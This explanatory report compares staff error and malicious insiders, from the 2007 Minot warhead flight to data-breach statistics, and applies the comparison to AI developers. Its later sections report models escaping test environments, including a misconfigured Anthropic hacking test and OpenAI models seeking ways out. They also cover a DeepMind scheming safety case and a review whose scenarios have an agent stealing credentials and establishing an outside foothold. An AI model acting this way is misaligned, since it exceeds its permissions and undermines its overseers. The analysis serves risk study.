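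The error began when staff replaced one of the two pylons due to fly on 30 August with another whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. They removed the warheads from the replacement, but the documents that crews used for daily work still listed the original pylon, which still had its warheads. In *Commander Directed Report of Investigation Concerning an Unauthorized Transfer of Nuclear Warheads*, Major General Raaberg found that the squadron had ignored its signed weekly schedule and worked from informal slides. At a meeting on 23 August, rushed because of a planned power cut, someone wrote down the wrong pylon and later copied the mistake onto a whiteboard.

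The rest happened in about a day:

1. At 8:49 on 29 August, the handling team opened the shelter that held the wrong pylon. They should have shone a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read the label inside. The pylon was out of the shelter 23 minutes later, which Raaberg considered too little time to check everything stored there.
2. The tow driver hitched up the pylon without checking the payload. The correct pylon, which the team had just moved, had paper signs on both sides. This one had none.
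3. A maintenance supervisor warned a colleague by phone that the pylon had not been through her workshop and wasn't ready. He looked at a schedule, couldn't find the pylon, and called the team at the shelter. Someone there told him he had the wrong schedule. A second schedule and the whiteboard both listed the pylon, so he let the move continue.
4. The munitions control centre gave permission for the move without looking in its database, which showed that the pylon carried warheads.
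5. The next morning, the bomber's radar navigator checked one missile out of 12. It was on the correct pylon.

The B-52 took off at 8:40 and landed at Barksdale at 11:23, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon* (2007). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that it then stood on the ramp for nine hours before a Barksdale crew followed the procedure and found the warheads. These times imply that the warheads had been missing for roughly 35 hours without anyone at Minot noticing. Senator Carl Levin put the time at more than 36 hours in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008).

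### How each team relied on the one before

In James Reason's terms, the errors at Minot were a mixture of lapses, mistakes and violations.

| Who | What they failed to do | Most likely kind of error | Why the load seemed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedulers and supervisors | Record the change of pylon in every document | Lapse, after a routine violation (using slides instead of the schedule) | Colleagues' slides and notes listed it |
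| Handling team | Read the label in each missile | Violation, or a mistake about what the check required | Their supervisor had told them which pylons to move |
| Tow driver | Check the payload before hitching up | Routine violation | The handling team had released the pylon |
| Munitions controller | Look up the pylon in the database | Mistake, since nobody had trained him to do this | The team had asked to move it |
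| Radar navigator | Check all 12 missiles | Mistake if training had taught spot checks, otherwise a violation | The load had reached the aircraft |

The reasons in the last column are partly inference, because several of the people involved declined to testify. The Defense Science Board adds that the aircraft's crew chief should also have checked the payload. Overall, the incident was negligent rather than accidental, but some of the people involved may not have known they were breaking a rule. Investigators who interviewed other crews found that some did not think "verify" meant a physical check.

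Raaberg summed up the scheduling failure as "too much trust and no verification", which also describes what happened afterwards. Each check was supposed to catch earlier errors, but the people responsible for it took the pylon's arrival as a sign that earlier checks had gone well. The phone call is the clearest example. The maintenance supervisor knew independently that the pylon wasn't ready. Her colleague weighed this against a schedule and a whiteboard, which looked like two confirmations but probably both repeated the error in the slides.

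The defences had also weakened over the years. Crews had once signed a form with the weapons' serial numbers at every handover. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles. Sheets of paper had replaced the placards and orange cones once placed around harmless pylons. To save time, crews had started to hitch up trailers during the inspection instead of after it. The Defense Science Board found that inspections had not detected these gradual changes, which are the sort that Diane Vaughan described at NASA.

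Screening had not kept these people away from the weapons. Some of them must have held PRP certification at the time, because the Air Force withdrew it after the flight, temporarily in some cases and permanently in others. It also temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties.

Closer attention to past performance might have prevented the flight if it had led to a team member's removal. A sergeant on the handling team had been one of two people who failed a surprise test of the same missile checks in June, two months earlier. A noncommissioned officer on the team, possibly the same man (the published report blacks out the names), had received a written reprimand for not following a checklist. But schedulers, a driver, a controller and a navigator also made errors, and they worked for two bases. The PRP also depends on people applying it correctly. Raaberg notes that Barksdale failed an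 inspection in 2005 partly because bomber crew without PRP certification had handled documents containing nuclear codes.

### Declining attention to the nuclear mission

The Defense Science Board blamed a loss of focus that began when the Cold War ended. In 1992 the Air Force closed Strategic Air Command, which had run its nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and divided its forces among three other commands. By 2007 the highest-ranking officer working mainly on nuclear weapons in the Air Force's operations staff was a colonel. B-52 aircrews and weapons handlers estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission. Many had come to treat loading a nuclear weapon as an exercise, because they loaded weapons onto aircraft and then unloaded them again. Advisory groups had warned of declining attention in 1995, 1998 and 2006, with little lasting effect.

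Major General Richard Newton, who presented Raaberg's findings to the press, repeatedly called the flight an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen, but he also said that adherence to weapons-handling standards had eroded at both bases. Senator John Warner said in a statement for the Senate hearing that these conclusions seemed to conflict. People at the hearing also disagreed about what the Air Force's wider review had found. Levin thought it had found a lack of commitment to the nuclear mission, starting with senior leaders, while an Air Force general testified that it had found the commitment strong.

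A second incident made the "isolated" explanation much harder to believe. In August 2006 a military depot in Utah shipped Taiwan four containers of classified fuse assemblies for Minuteman III nuclear missiles instead of the helicopter batteries it had ordered. The containers held no nuclear material. Admiral Donald's *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan* (2008) found that the assemblies stayed under Taiwanese military control for about 17 months. Contractors at the depot routinely did not open containers with missing markings, although the rules required them to. The US logistics agency received a report of a discrepancy in January 2007, but nobody resolved it until March 2008.

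The people who shipped the fuses relied on a label, much as the people at Minot had relied on a whiteboard. But this case is weaker evidence about screening than Minot is, because the depot treated the containers as ordinary supplies and it's unclear how many of the people who handled them were in the PRP.

Donald concluded that both incidents stemmed from the erosion of nuclear standards and a lack of effective oversight by Air Force leaders. Lewis writes in *Donald Report* that Defense Secretary Robert Gates held the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff accountable.

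The explanation that attention had declined calls for a little caution, partly because it suits people who want more money and prestige for nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* criticised a later inquiry, led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, for moving from fixing the problems to promoting nuclear weapons. The explanation also fits the two cases unevenly. The misplaced fuses belonged to land-based missiles, and Donald found degraded standards and competence in that force, yet three months before Donald's report the Defense Science Board had described the missile crews as tightly focused on their mission. A unit's focus on its main mission evidently doesn't guarantee that someone keeps track of the spare parts.

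### How dangerous was the flight?

None of the warheads detonated, and there was little chance that one would. Raaberg reports that the bomber's crew could not have armed or launched the missiles, and that nobody supplied power to them during the flight. These protections worked even though every check before take-off failed, because they didn't depend on anyone noticing the warheads.

The Air Force went further and told the Senate that there was "never any unsafe condition". That is hard to accept, because the crew could have dropped the missiles in an emergency without knowing they were nuclear-armed. Levin warned that this could have spread dangerous nuclear material for miles even if the warheads didn't explode. When a reporter asked whether the bomber had been guarded overnight as well as it would have been if anyone had known about the warheads, Newton said only that it was on a secure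 flightline.

Weapon design has also come close to failing. After a B-52 broke up over North Carolina in 1961, investigators found that several safety switches on one of its bombs had apparently failed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later said that the arming mechanism had gone through all but one of its six or seven steps, as The New Atlantis (2008) recounts. Designers have since made nuclear weapons much safer.

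Screening may also have prevented disasters that nobody knows about. A disloyal or psychotic person with access to a nuclear weapon could do far more harm than the Minot crews did, so a programme that keeps out even a few such people may be well worth its cost. It probably prevents some errors too, because drunk, drugged or exhausted people make more of them. Minot doesn't refute any of this, because one failure out of an unpublished number of weapons movements can't show how often screened crews make errors, or whether unscreened crews would make more.

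### Can such organisations avoid serious accidents?

Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether organisations can prevent serious accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and where problems spread too quickly for anyone to stop them. The high-reliability school, which began with Todd La Porte and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These researchers attributed the low accident rates to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, authority for junior staff to act, and a willingness to learn from errors.

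Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses, even though no weapon had ever detonated by accident, which should have made this an easy case for the high-reliability school. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off for what they thought was a war. Nobody involved was disloyal or drunk, and an officer stopped the pilots in time.

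Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's view better. He argued that extra safeguards can make a system harder to understand, and that organisations often learn the wrong lessons because their members want to avoid blame. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organisations achieve unusual reliability, and had never claimed that these organisations could avoid all accidents.

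Both sides can cite Minot. A high-reliability theorist can point out that the Air Force had let most of the conditions on the school's list lapse, so a failure was to be expected, and that the crew at Barksdale did catch the error. Sagan's supporters can reply that an organisation with every reason to maintain those conditions still failed to, despite more than a decade of warnings. Sagan's supporters have the stronger argument, because a theory of how to be reliable is of limited use if organisations can't keep following it. Perrow's original theory fits Minot less well, because nothing there was especially complex or fast. The staff had a day and a half to notice the error and needed only a flashlight to see it.

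Recovery seems possible but slow. Three and a half years after the flight, according to Kristensen in *Defense Science Board*, reviewers found progress but also serious remaining problems. They recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

Neither school expects trustworthy staff to be enough to prevent errors. Sagan's work even suggests that screening could make staff less careful. In a later article he warned of "social shirking", in which people take less care because they assume that others will do the job. Staff may be more inclined to assume this if they know that all their colleagues have passed a demanding screening. Whether screening had this effect at Minot is speculation, since people who work together every day tend to trust each other anyway.

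### What carries over to AI developers

In the Minot case, dangerous and harmless objects looked alike, and staff relied on records to tell them apart. An AI developer has the same problem distinguishing a model with its safeguards on from a copy with them turned off, or an isolated test system from an online one. Anthropic's staff mistook an online test system for an isolated one when they wrote Claude's prompt, and better-screened staff could easily have done the same.

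In other respects, AI models look harder to control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are few and have serial numbers, so after Minot the Air Force could count its whole stockpile and confirm that nothing else was out of place. (It could not do the same for the fuse assemblies, because its records were incomplete.) A model's weights are files, and copying them to the wrong server leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

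A warhead also stays where staff put it and is inert until someone arms it. A model can act as soon as someone runs it with the right tools and permissions, with no separate arming step. Its own actions may then make the original error worse, as happened when OpenAI's models searched for ways out of their test environment.

Staff at AI developers also use models constantly, whereas Minot's crews moved nuclear weapons only occasionally. Constant use creates many more opportunities for error, but it gives staff more of the practice and feedback that the bomber crews lacked. Engineers can also have software check a permission every time instead of relying on a person to do it.

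The B-52 crews were attentive to their main job, which by 2007 was conventional bombing, but less so to the nuclear checklist. AI developers could have the same problem, even though their main job is working with models. Their equivalent of the nuclear checklist is probably the work that gets in the way of research, such as reviewing permissions or confirming that a test machine is offline.

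## Do errors dominate catastrophic harm, or only frequent harm?

Errors cause most insider incidents and probably most of the total loss, but it is unclear whether errors or malicious insiders cause the worst events. People often treat these as one claim, although each part needs different evidence:

- Errors are the most frequent insider incidents. Counting is enough to test this, and the counts favour errors by about two to one.
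- Errors cause the most total loss. This depends on the average cost of an incident as well as the number of incidents.
- Errors cause the worst events. This depends on a few very large incidents, which most studies are too small to include.

A company can budget for next year's incidents using the total loss, but a developer deciding whether staff may use a model capable of irreversible damage needs to know about the worst events, even if they are very rare.

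### How rare incidents can matter more than common ones

Some data breaches are thousands of times larger than others. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if a few very large events make up much of the total. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) covers 1,713 breaches at US organisations, each of more than 10,000 records. The largest accounted for about 30% of all the records breached.

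A simple formula describes many heavy tails:

N(s) = λ(s₀/s)^α

Here N(s) is the expected number of incidents a year that cost more than s, s₀ is the smallest loss that counts as an incident, and λ is the number of incidents a year above that minimum. The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. Doubling s cuts the number of incidents to a quarter if α is 2, but only to about 35% if α is 1.5, so a lower exponent means a heavier tail. Maillart and Sornette (2008) found in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* that a curve of this shape adequately described thefts of more than about 70,000 identities, but not smaller ones.

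Suppose a group of companies has 300 errors and 100 malicious incidents a year that each cost at least $100,000, and that the exponent is 2 for errors and 1.5 for malice. These numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

| | Errors (α = 2) | Malicious incidents (α = 1.5) | Errors if α falls to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year above $100,000 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Above $400,000 | 18.8 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
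| Above $900,000 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 11.1 |
| Above $10 million | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Total loss a year | $60 million | $30 million | $90 million |

The average loss per incident is s₀ × α/(α − 1) when α is above 1. That is $200,000 for an error and $300,000 for a malicious incident, so errors cause twice the total loss. But the two kinds are equally common above nine times the minimum size, and malicious incidents are the majority above any higher threshold. Above 100 times the minimum, they are 3.3 times as common as errors. An analyst who knew only the number of incidents and the total loss would conclude that errors were the bigger problem, and would miss that most of the largest incidents are malicious.

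The last column assumes that powerful AI models make large errors easier, which lowers the exponent for errors to 1.5. The total number of errors stays the same, but those above $10 million become ten times as common. Errors then outnumber malicious incidents by three to one at every size.

Finding out which column was right would take a long time. With the original exponents, the companies would expect a malicious incident above $10 million about once in ten years and an error of that size about once in 33 years. In any five-year period, they would have about an even chance of seeing neither.

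Real breaches have much heavier tails than this example. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) estimated an exponent of 0.37 for the number of records in a breach. With that exponent, a breach of more than 50,000 records has a 14% chance of exceeding ten million (200^−0.37), or about 10% after accounting for the paper's assumed maximum size. With an exponent of 2, the chance would be one in 40,000.

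When the exponent is 1 or lower, the formula gives an infinite average loss. Actual losses are finite, because no breach can include more records than exist, but the few largest events then account for most of the total loss. Whatever causes those events probably also causes most of the loss, so the second and third claims become almost the same.

A heavy tail in the number of records breached does not necessarily imply an equally heavy tail in cost, because cost rises more slowly than breach size. If the tail exponent for records is α and cost rises with the number of records to the power γ, the tail exponent for cost is α/γ. The 2019 paper by Wheatley and colleagues cites two estimates of γ, 0.76 and 0.3. With α at 0.35, these give cost exponents of 0.46 and 1.17. The average is finite only when the exponent exceeds 1, so the average cost is infinite on the first estimate and finite on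 the second.

### What a malicious incident costs

The two best-known cost studies differ on whether malicious insider incidents cost more than unintentional ones. In the Ponemon Institute interviews, a malicious incident costs about as much as a negligent one. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) puts the average breach at $4.92 million when caused by a malicious insider and $3.62 million when caused by insider error. The malicious breaches cost 36% more on average, perhaps partly because companies took longer to identify and contain them (260 days compared with 213).

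If errors are about 2.2 times as common as malicious incidents, they cause 1.6 times as much total loss, even using IBM's cost figures. The average malicious incident would have to cost more than twice as much as the average error for malicious incidents to cause the greater total loss.

But neither comparison provides much evidence about catastrophes. The breaches in the 2025 study involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records, and the range in the 2026 study was nearly the same, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Even the largest is tiny compared with the worst breaches on record. *Some Remarks on Malicious and Negligent Data Breach Distribution Estimates* (Carfora and Orlando, 2022) cites an average cost of $42 million for breaches of more than a million records, about ten times the average for ordinary breaches at the time.

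Ponemon's study has a similar problem, even though it includes about 2,000 malicious incidents. If one malicious incident in 10,000 cost $20 billion, that would add $2 million to the true average cost of a malicious incident and make malice the larger source of total loss, despite its lower frequency. Yet a sample of 2,000 would have an 82% chance of containing no such case. The study's finding that malicious and negligent incidents cost nearly the same on average is therefore good evidence only about ordinary incidents.

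Verizon considers malicious insiders rare but writes that their impact can be "exceptionally damaging". It gives no figure for this, but it offers the plausible explanation that some of them are developers and system administrators with access to a lot of data. Verizon makes the same point about errors by developers and administrators. Wide access increases the damage a person can do, whether or not they intend harm.

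An older Verizon comparison can't support a claim about malice, because it doesn't separate malicious insiders from careless ones. As IBM paraphrases it, the average external threat compromises about 200 million records, while incidents involving an insider have exposed a billion or more. These figures also compare an average for outsiders with extreme cases for insiders.

### Breach sizes by cause

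The US data that Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette analysed do separate malicious insiders from accidents. They cover January 2005 to September 2017.

| Cause | Records breached |
|---|---|
| Hacking by outsiders | 7.9 billion |
| Accidental disclosure through software | 1.8 billion |
| Lost or stolen devices | 0.25 billion |
| Hacking by insiders | 0.088 billion |

Accidental disclosure exposed about 20 times as many records as malicious insiders did. Most of those records came from large web companies, where a single error can expose hundreds of millions of accounts. Excluding these companies, accidental disclosure still exposed roughly 300 million records, more than three times as many as malicious insiders.

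This is the best evidence here that errors cause more large-scale harm than malicious insiders, but it probably overstates the difference. Wheatley and colleagues note that in many of the listed breaches, someone left data exposed but, by chance, nobody exploited it. Malicious insiders usually take records to use them. The count also excludes harm that doesn't involve personal records, such as an employee selling the design of a new chip to a rival.

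Outside hackers breached more records than all the other causes combined. The distribution of their breach sizes has also become more heavy-tailed, with its exponent falling from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. Other kinds of breach were less extreme, and their sizes stayed roughly stable. This pattern may not apply to insiders, because outside hackers can attack thousands of companies and choose the most valuable, while a malicious insider can usually attack only one. If it did apply, malice would cause the worst insider events.

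*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) compared malicious and negligent events in three large databases, with results that depended on the database. In a database of public reports from many sources, malicious events cost more, but negligent ones affected slightly more people. In a database limited to losses above $100,000, negligent events cost more. In a third, limited to data breaches, malicious events involved more records. The researchers suggest that the first two differ on cost because the first includes more accidental disclosures, which tend to be cheap.

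In these databases, the tail of losses from malicious events became heavier over time, while the tail for negligent events stayed the same or became lighter. Most of the losses studied predate the widespread use of coding agents, so the trend doesn't show how such agents will affect the size of errors. But it also doesn't support the idea that errors were already becoming more extreme.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) studied both malicious and negligent breaches in *Hype and heavy tails* and found no general growth in size, according to Berkeley Lab's *Is Your Digital Information More at Risk Today than 10 Years Ago?* That can be true even if the tail for hacking became heavier, because a trend in one type of breach can disappear in the overall figures.

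The comparison between malicious and negligent breaches also depends on how researchers classify them. In these databases, "malicious" covers both outside hackers and thieving employees, while "negligent" can include the theft of a laptop from a car. The choice of industries can also reverse which type is more common. Healthcare providers had about three quarters of the breaches that Carfora and Orlando examined, and most of those were negligent. Without healthcare, 720 malicious breaches and 512 negligent ones remained.

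### Extreme accidents and attacks in other fields

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. The update required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and the company's checks missed the mismatch. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft.

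The obvious comparison is NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in June 2017. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers hid the program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, from which it spread to companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

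The twofold difference between the two estimates is imprecise because they cover different things. Parametrix left out smaller companies and most of the world outside the United States. But a mistake by well-meaning staff at CrowdStrike did damage of the same order of magnitude as NotPetya, one of the most destructive cyberattacks in history. Both incidents spread through software updates that customers trusted, and CrowdStrike's lack of a gradual release was a latent condition.

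The comparison also shows how malice can make an event worse. CrowdStrike withdrew its update after 78 minutes, and technicians could repair most machines by deleting a file. NotPetya's developers designed it to spread by itself and make data unrecoverable. Someone at CrowdStrike who wanted to do harm might have used the same access to millions of computers to cause much greater damage.

Biological accidents have killed more people than biological terrorism. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and the next shift started the machinery without knowing it was missing. In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared two decades earlier returned and killed roughly 700,000 people by a common estimate. Its genes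 had barely changed, so many scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a failed vaccine trial.

By contrast, the anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent them, which would make him a malicious insider, but he died before any trial. In 1984, members of a religious group in Oregon contaminated salad bars with salmonella, which made 751 people ill but killed nobody.

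Including deliberate releases by states changes the comparison. The Japanese army used plague and other diseases against Chinese civilians during the Second World War, and some estimates of the deaths run into the hundreds of thousands. Scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. If it did, accidents have killed far more people than all known deliberate releases together. The answer can therefore depend on the cause of one event, which is a typical problem with heavy-tailed harms.

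Advance estimates of the risk have not settled the question either. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated that a laboratory doing such research has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of accidentally causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose laboratory did this work, replied with an estimate millions of times lower. Estimates of deliberate release are no firmer, because they require guesses about how many people would want to release a pathogen and be able to do so.

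### Why malice might cause the worst events

A malicious insider looks for the most damaging action available, while a person who makes an error takes a more or less random one. Most wrong commands fail or break something minor. Somebody who wants to destroy a company's work can find the backups and delete them first.

Malicious insiders also work around the defences that stop errors. Suppose the invented company from earlier, with 250 consequential errors and two betrayals a year, has three independent defences that each miss one error in ten. Then 0.25 errors a year get past all three (250 × 0.1³). If a malicious insider who has studied the defences gets past each one half the time, 0.25 betrayals a year also succeed (2 × 0.5³), even though errors are 125 times as common. If the insider can switch off all three defences, two betrayals a year succeed, and successful betrayals outnumber uncaught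 errors by eight to one.

If a defence has failed without anyone noticing and only two still work, the same arithmetic gives 2.5 errors a year getting through, compared with 0.5 betrayals. So the comparison depends heavily on latent conditions, and a company that assumes all its defences work may be wrong about which threat is larger.

Another reply is that few malicious insiders want a catastrophe. Verizon describes employees who steal data to take to a new employer or to start a competing business. Such a thief wants the data to stay valuable and the theft to stay secret, and has no reason to wreck a training cluster. This reduces the number of malicious insiders who would aim for the worst outcome, but not to zero. A thief can also enable a disaster without wanting one, since someone who sells a model's weights can't control what the buyer does with them.

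### Why error might cause the worst events

Staff have many more opportunities to make errors than to betray the company, so even a very small chance of disaster per error can add up. The threat of prison may deter a thief, but it hardly prevents errors, because an engineer who believes she is connected to a test system doesn't think she is doing anything wrong.

One might reply that an error usually stops growing once someone notices it, because nobody is trying to hide it or keep it going. CrowdStrike, for example, withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes. IBM's detection times also support this, though the difference between 213 days for errors and 260 for malicious insiders is not large.

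AI agents weaken this reply. In Anthropic's misconfigured hacking tests, a human error set off persistent, goal-directed behaviour normally expected only from an attacker. If future models are more capable and staff give them wider permissions, the worst harm from an error could come much closer to the worst harm from malice. This is the best reason to think the exponent for errors could fall.

But the same models would also help malicious insiders, so the tail for malicious incidents could become heavier too. In the worked example, suppose the exponent for errors falls from 2 to 1.5 and the exponent for malice falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Errors would still outnumber malicious incidents up to 39 times the minimum size, or $3.9 million, but malicious incidents would be more common above that. Errors would be more common at every size only if powerful models increased the harm careless people do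 by enough more than the harm malicious people do to close the gap between the two exponents.

It is plausible that errors will dominate catastrophic harm, at least where agents have wide permissions. A skilled saboteur could already do a lot of damage by hand, so an agent may add relatively little to what he can achieve. A careless engineer would not have the patience or intention to get past five obstacles in a row, but an agent can do it for her. Developers also train models to refuse openly harmful requests, which may hinder a saboteur more than an engineer with an innocent goal. That difference disappears if staff use versions without those safeguards. These are arguments about mechanisms, and nobody has measured the exponents.

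### Why the AI incidents so far cannot settle the question

Most of the known incidents at AI developers involve error, and the most serious ones, the break-ins during hacking tests, involved no malicious employee. But in 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for deliberately interfering with a model's training, though it called reports of huge losses exaggerated. The same year, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. None of these cases was a catastrophe, so they aren't direct evidence of what causes catastrophes.

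There are also too few incidents to estimate the tails. The standard error of an estimated exponent is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number of incidents. With 15 errors and a true exponent of 2, the standard error is about 0.5, which is as large as the difference between the two exponents in the worked example. Halving it would take about 64 comparable errors, and estimating the other exponent as precisely would take a similar number of malicious incidents. The incidents would also need a common measure of size, and it is hard to say how many leaked source files are as bad as one stolen credential.

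Researchers have underestimated the worst case even with large datasets. Using breaches from 2000 to 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a maximum size of about 200 million records and expected that maximum to grow by half over five years. Yahoo's 2013 breach affected nearly 3 billion accounts, about 15 times the estimated maximum. The breach had already happened when they made the estimate, but the full number was not yet public. An AI developer could likewise have suffered a serious theft that it has not discovered or has kept secret.

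Any exponent estimated from these incidents would also reflect the models of 2025 and 2026, and the same errors could do much more harm with later models.

Near misses could provide better evidence sooner. Wheatley and colleagues (2019) recommend borrowing precursor analysis from nuclear safety, a method that estimates how likely a near-accident was to become an accident. They give the example of the Fukushima Daini power station, which kept one external power line after the 2011 tsunami while the neighbouring Daiichi station lost all power, and ask whether Daini was better or just lucky. Databases that record only losses above a minimum leave such cases out.

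A developer could apply the method to tests that were open to the internet by mistake, including those in which the model never went online. The developer would estimate how often the model would have found a way out, how much damage it could have done before someone noticed, and whether any other defence would have stopped it. It could make the same estimates for a malicious employee with the same access. The results would still be rough, but the developer could compare the two risks without waiting for a catastrophe.

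## Do developers' safety documents and the law cover errors by staff?

Developers' safety documents and the law only partly cover errors by staff. When developers write about dangerous insiders, they mostly mean people who intend harm. The laws in California, New York and the European Union generally don't require intent to harm, so they can apply to errors. But the California and New York laws focus on harm far greater than any that staff errors at AI developers are known to have caused.

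### What developers have written about internal use

The clearest published version of the trusted-insider argument comes from outside the companies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes, but does not endorse, the reasoning that companies can accept the risks of reduced safeguards internally because "users are employees rather than anonymous actors". The paper adds that an employee could steer an internal system towards harmful goals deliberately or by writing a bad prompt.

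The developers' own statements are more guarded. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, cite three of them, none of which states the argument outright:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for safeguards that withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) describes extra measures for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control.
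- Anthropic's Risk Report (February 2026) admits that "sophisticated insiders" are beyond what its current security standard can stop.

These passages show that OpenAI and Anthropic don't assume every employee is trustworthy. But the passages are about malicious people and misbehaving models, not mistakes such as a tired engineer granting the wrong permission. Anthropic has discussed staff error elsewhere, for example in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview and in its plans to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

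A survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) provides some evidence about practice. The institute campaigns on risks from AI and grades developers' safety practices. Cumming (2025), in *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*, notes that five leading companies took part: OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The Future of Life Institute asked AI companies what safety testing they required before broad internal deployment. OpenAI answered that it would require extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached, or was forecast to reach, the "Critical" level of its framework, and that it had no such model at the time. One company had no formal requirements for internal deployment, and another applied the same requirements as for a public release. Companies differed on whether outside testers finished their work before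 or after broad internal use began.

In their answers on safeguards, two companies said they limited "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, to staff who had applied with a research need, and only for a limited time. One also used protections against misuse while the model was running. The other logged all internal inputs and outputs and kept them for at least 30 days. No published answer included analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity, although that was one of the options.

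Time limits protect against one kind of error, because access that somebody forgets to remove expires anyway. But none of the survey's options was about preventing staff mistakes, such as by checking that an agent has the permissions its user thinks it has, so the survey can't show whether the companies took such measures.

### The external review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In May 2025 Google DeepMind published one for the internal use of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In outline:

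1. People under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, unless they are exceptionally good at evading it.
2. A misaligned AI under similar oversight would therefore need the stealth of the most skilled humans, as well as a basic awareness of its own situation.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of both.
4. So it could not cause severe harm.

The first step resembles the trusted-insider argument, but it relies on oversight instead of good intentions. It would also be more reassuring if it were true. If nearly all employees would fail to cause severe harm even if they tried, it is natural to conclude that they won't cause it by accident.

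Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found little support for that step. DeepMind had labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically been sufficient. In response, they cited accidents, including two that did not require anyone to evade oversight. One was the CrowdStrike outage of 2024. The other was at the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software deployment in August 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

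CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which they defined as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also mention the French bank Société Générale, but its huge trading loss in 2008 involved a trader who concealed his positions, so the case fits the reviewers' view no better than it fits DeepMind's view that an insider needs stealth.

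The reviewers then worked out ways in which an internal model could cause severe harm. One class is harm "triggered unintentionally" by an employee. They describe several errors that could lead to it:

- An engineer gives an agent more permissions than its task needs, such as write access to every code repository.
- Someone reuses production credentials in a staging system, where staff try out changes before release.
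- A user switches off approval prompts because they slow the work down.
- An employee has wrong beliefs about what the agent can reach, how fast it can act or what the monitoring covers.

In one of their scenarios, a safety researcher tests an agent in a sandbox with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access. The agent collects credentials, sends some of them outside the company and establishes a foothold there. In another, a coding agent changes the settings of a live service. The change passes the automated checks, and a colleague approves it without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. The service then fails under ordinary variations in traffic, along with the payment companies, airlines and hospitals that depend on it.

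Neither scenario requires the model to be stealthy or aware of its situation, though both abilities would help. The model could therefore take part in a disaster even if DeepMind's tests were entirely accurate. The reviewers consider such scenarios moderately plausible without extra defences, and write that human error "should be expected as a baseline assumption". Their ratings are the judgement of a six-person team, not measured probabilities. The January break-in during one of Anthropic's tests makes the sandbox scenario more realistic, but the reviewers could not have known about it. When they published the scenario in April 2026, Anthropic had not yet discovered the break-in.

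The reviewers asked DeepMind for several changes that bear on staff error:

- State that the headline claim covers only harm through scheming, or add arguments about the other routes to harm.
- Provide evidence that human reviewers and automatic monitors work in realistic conditions.
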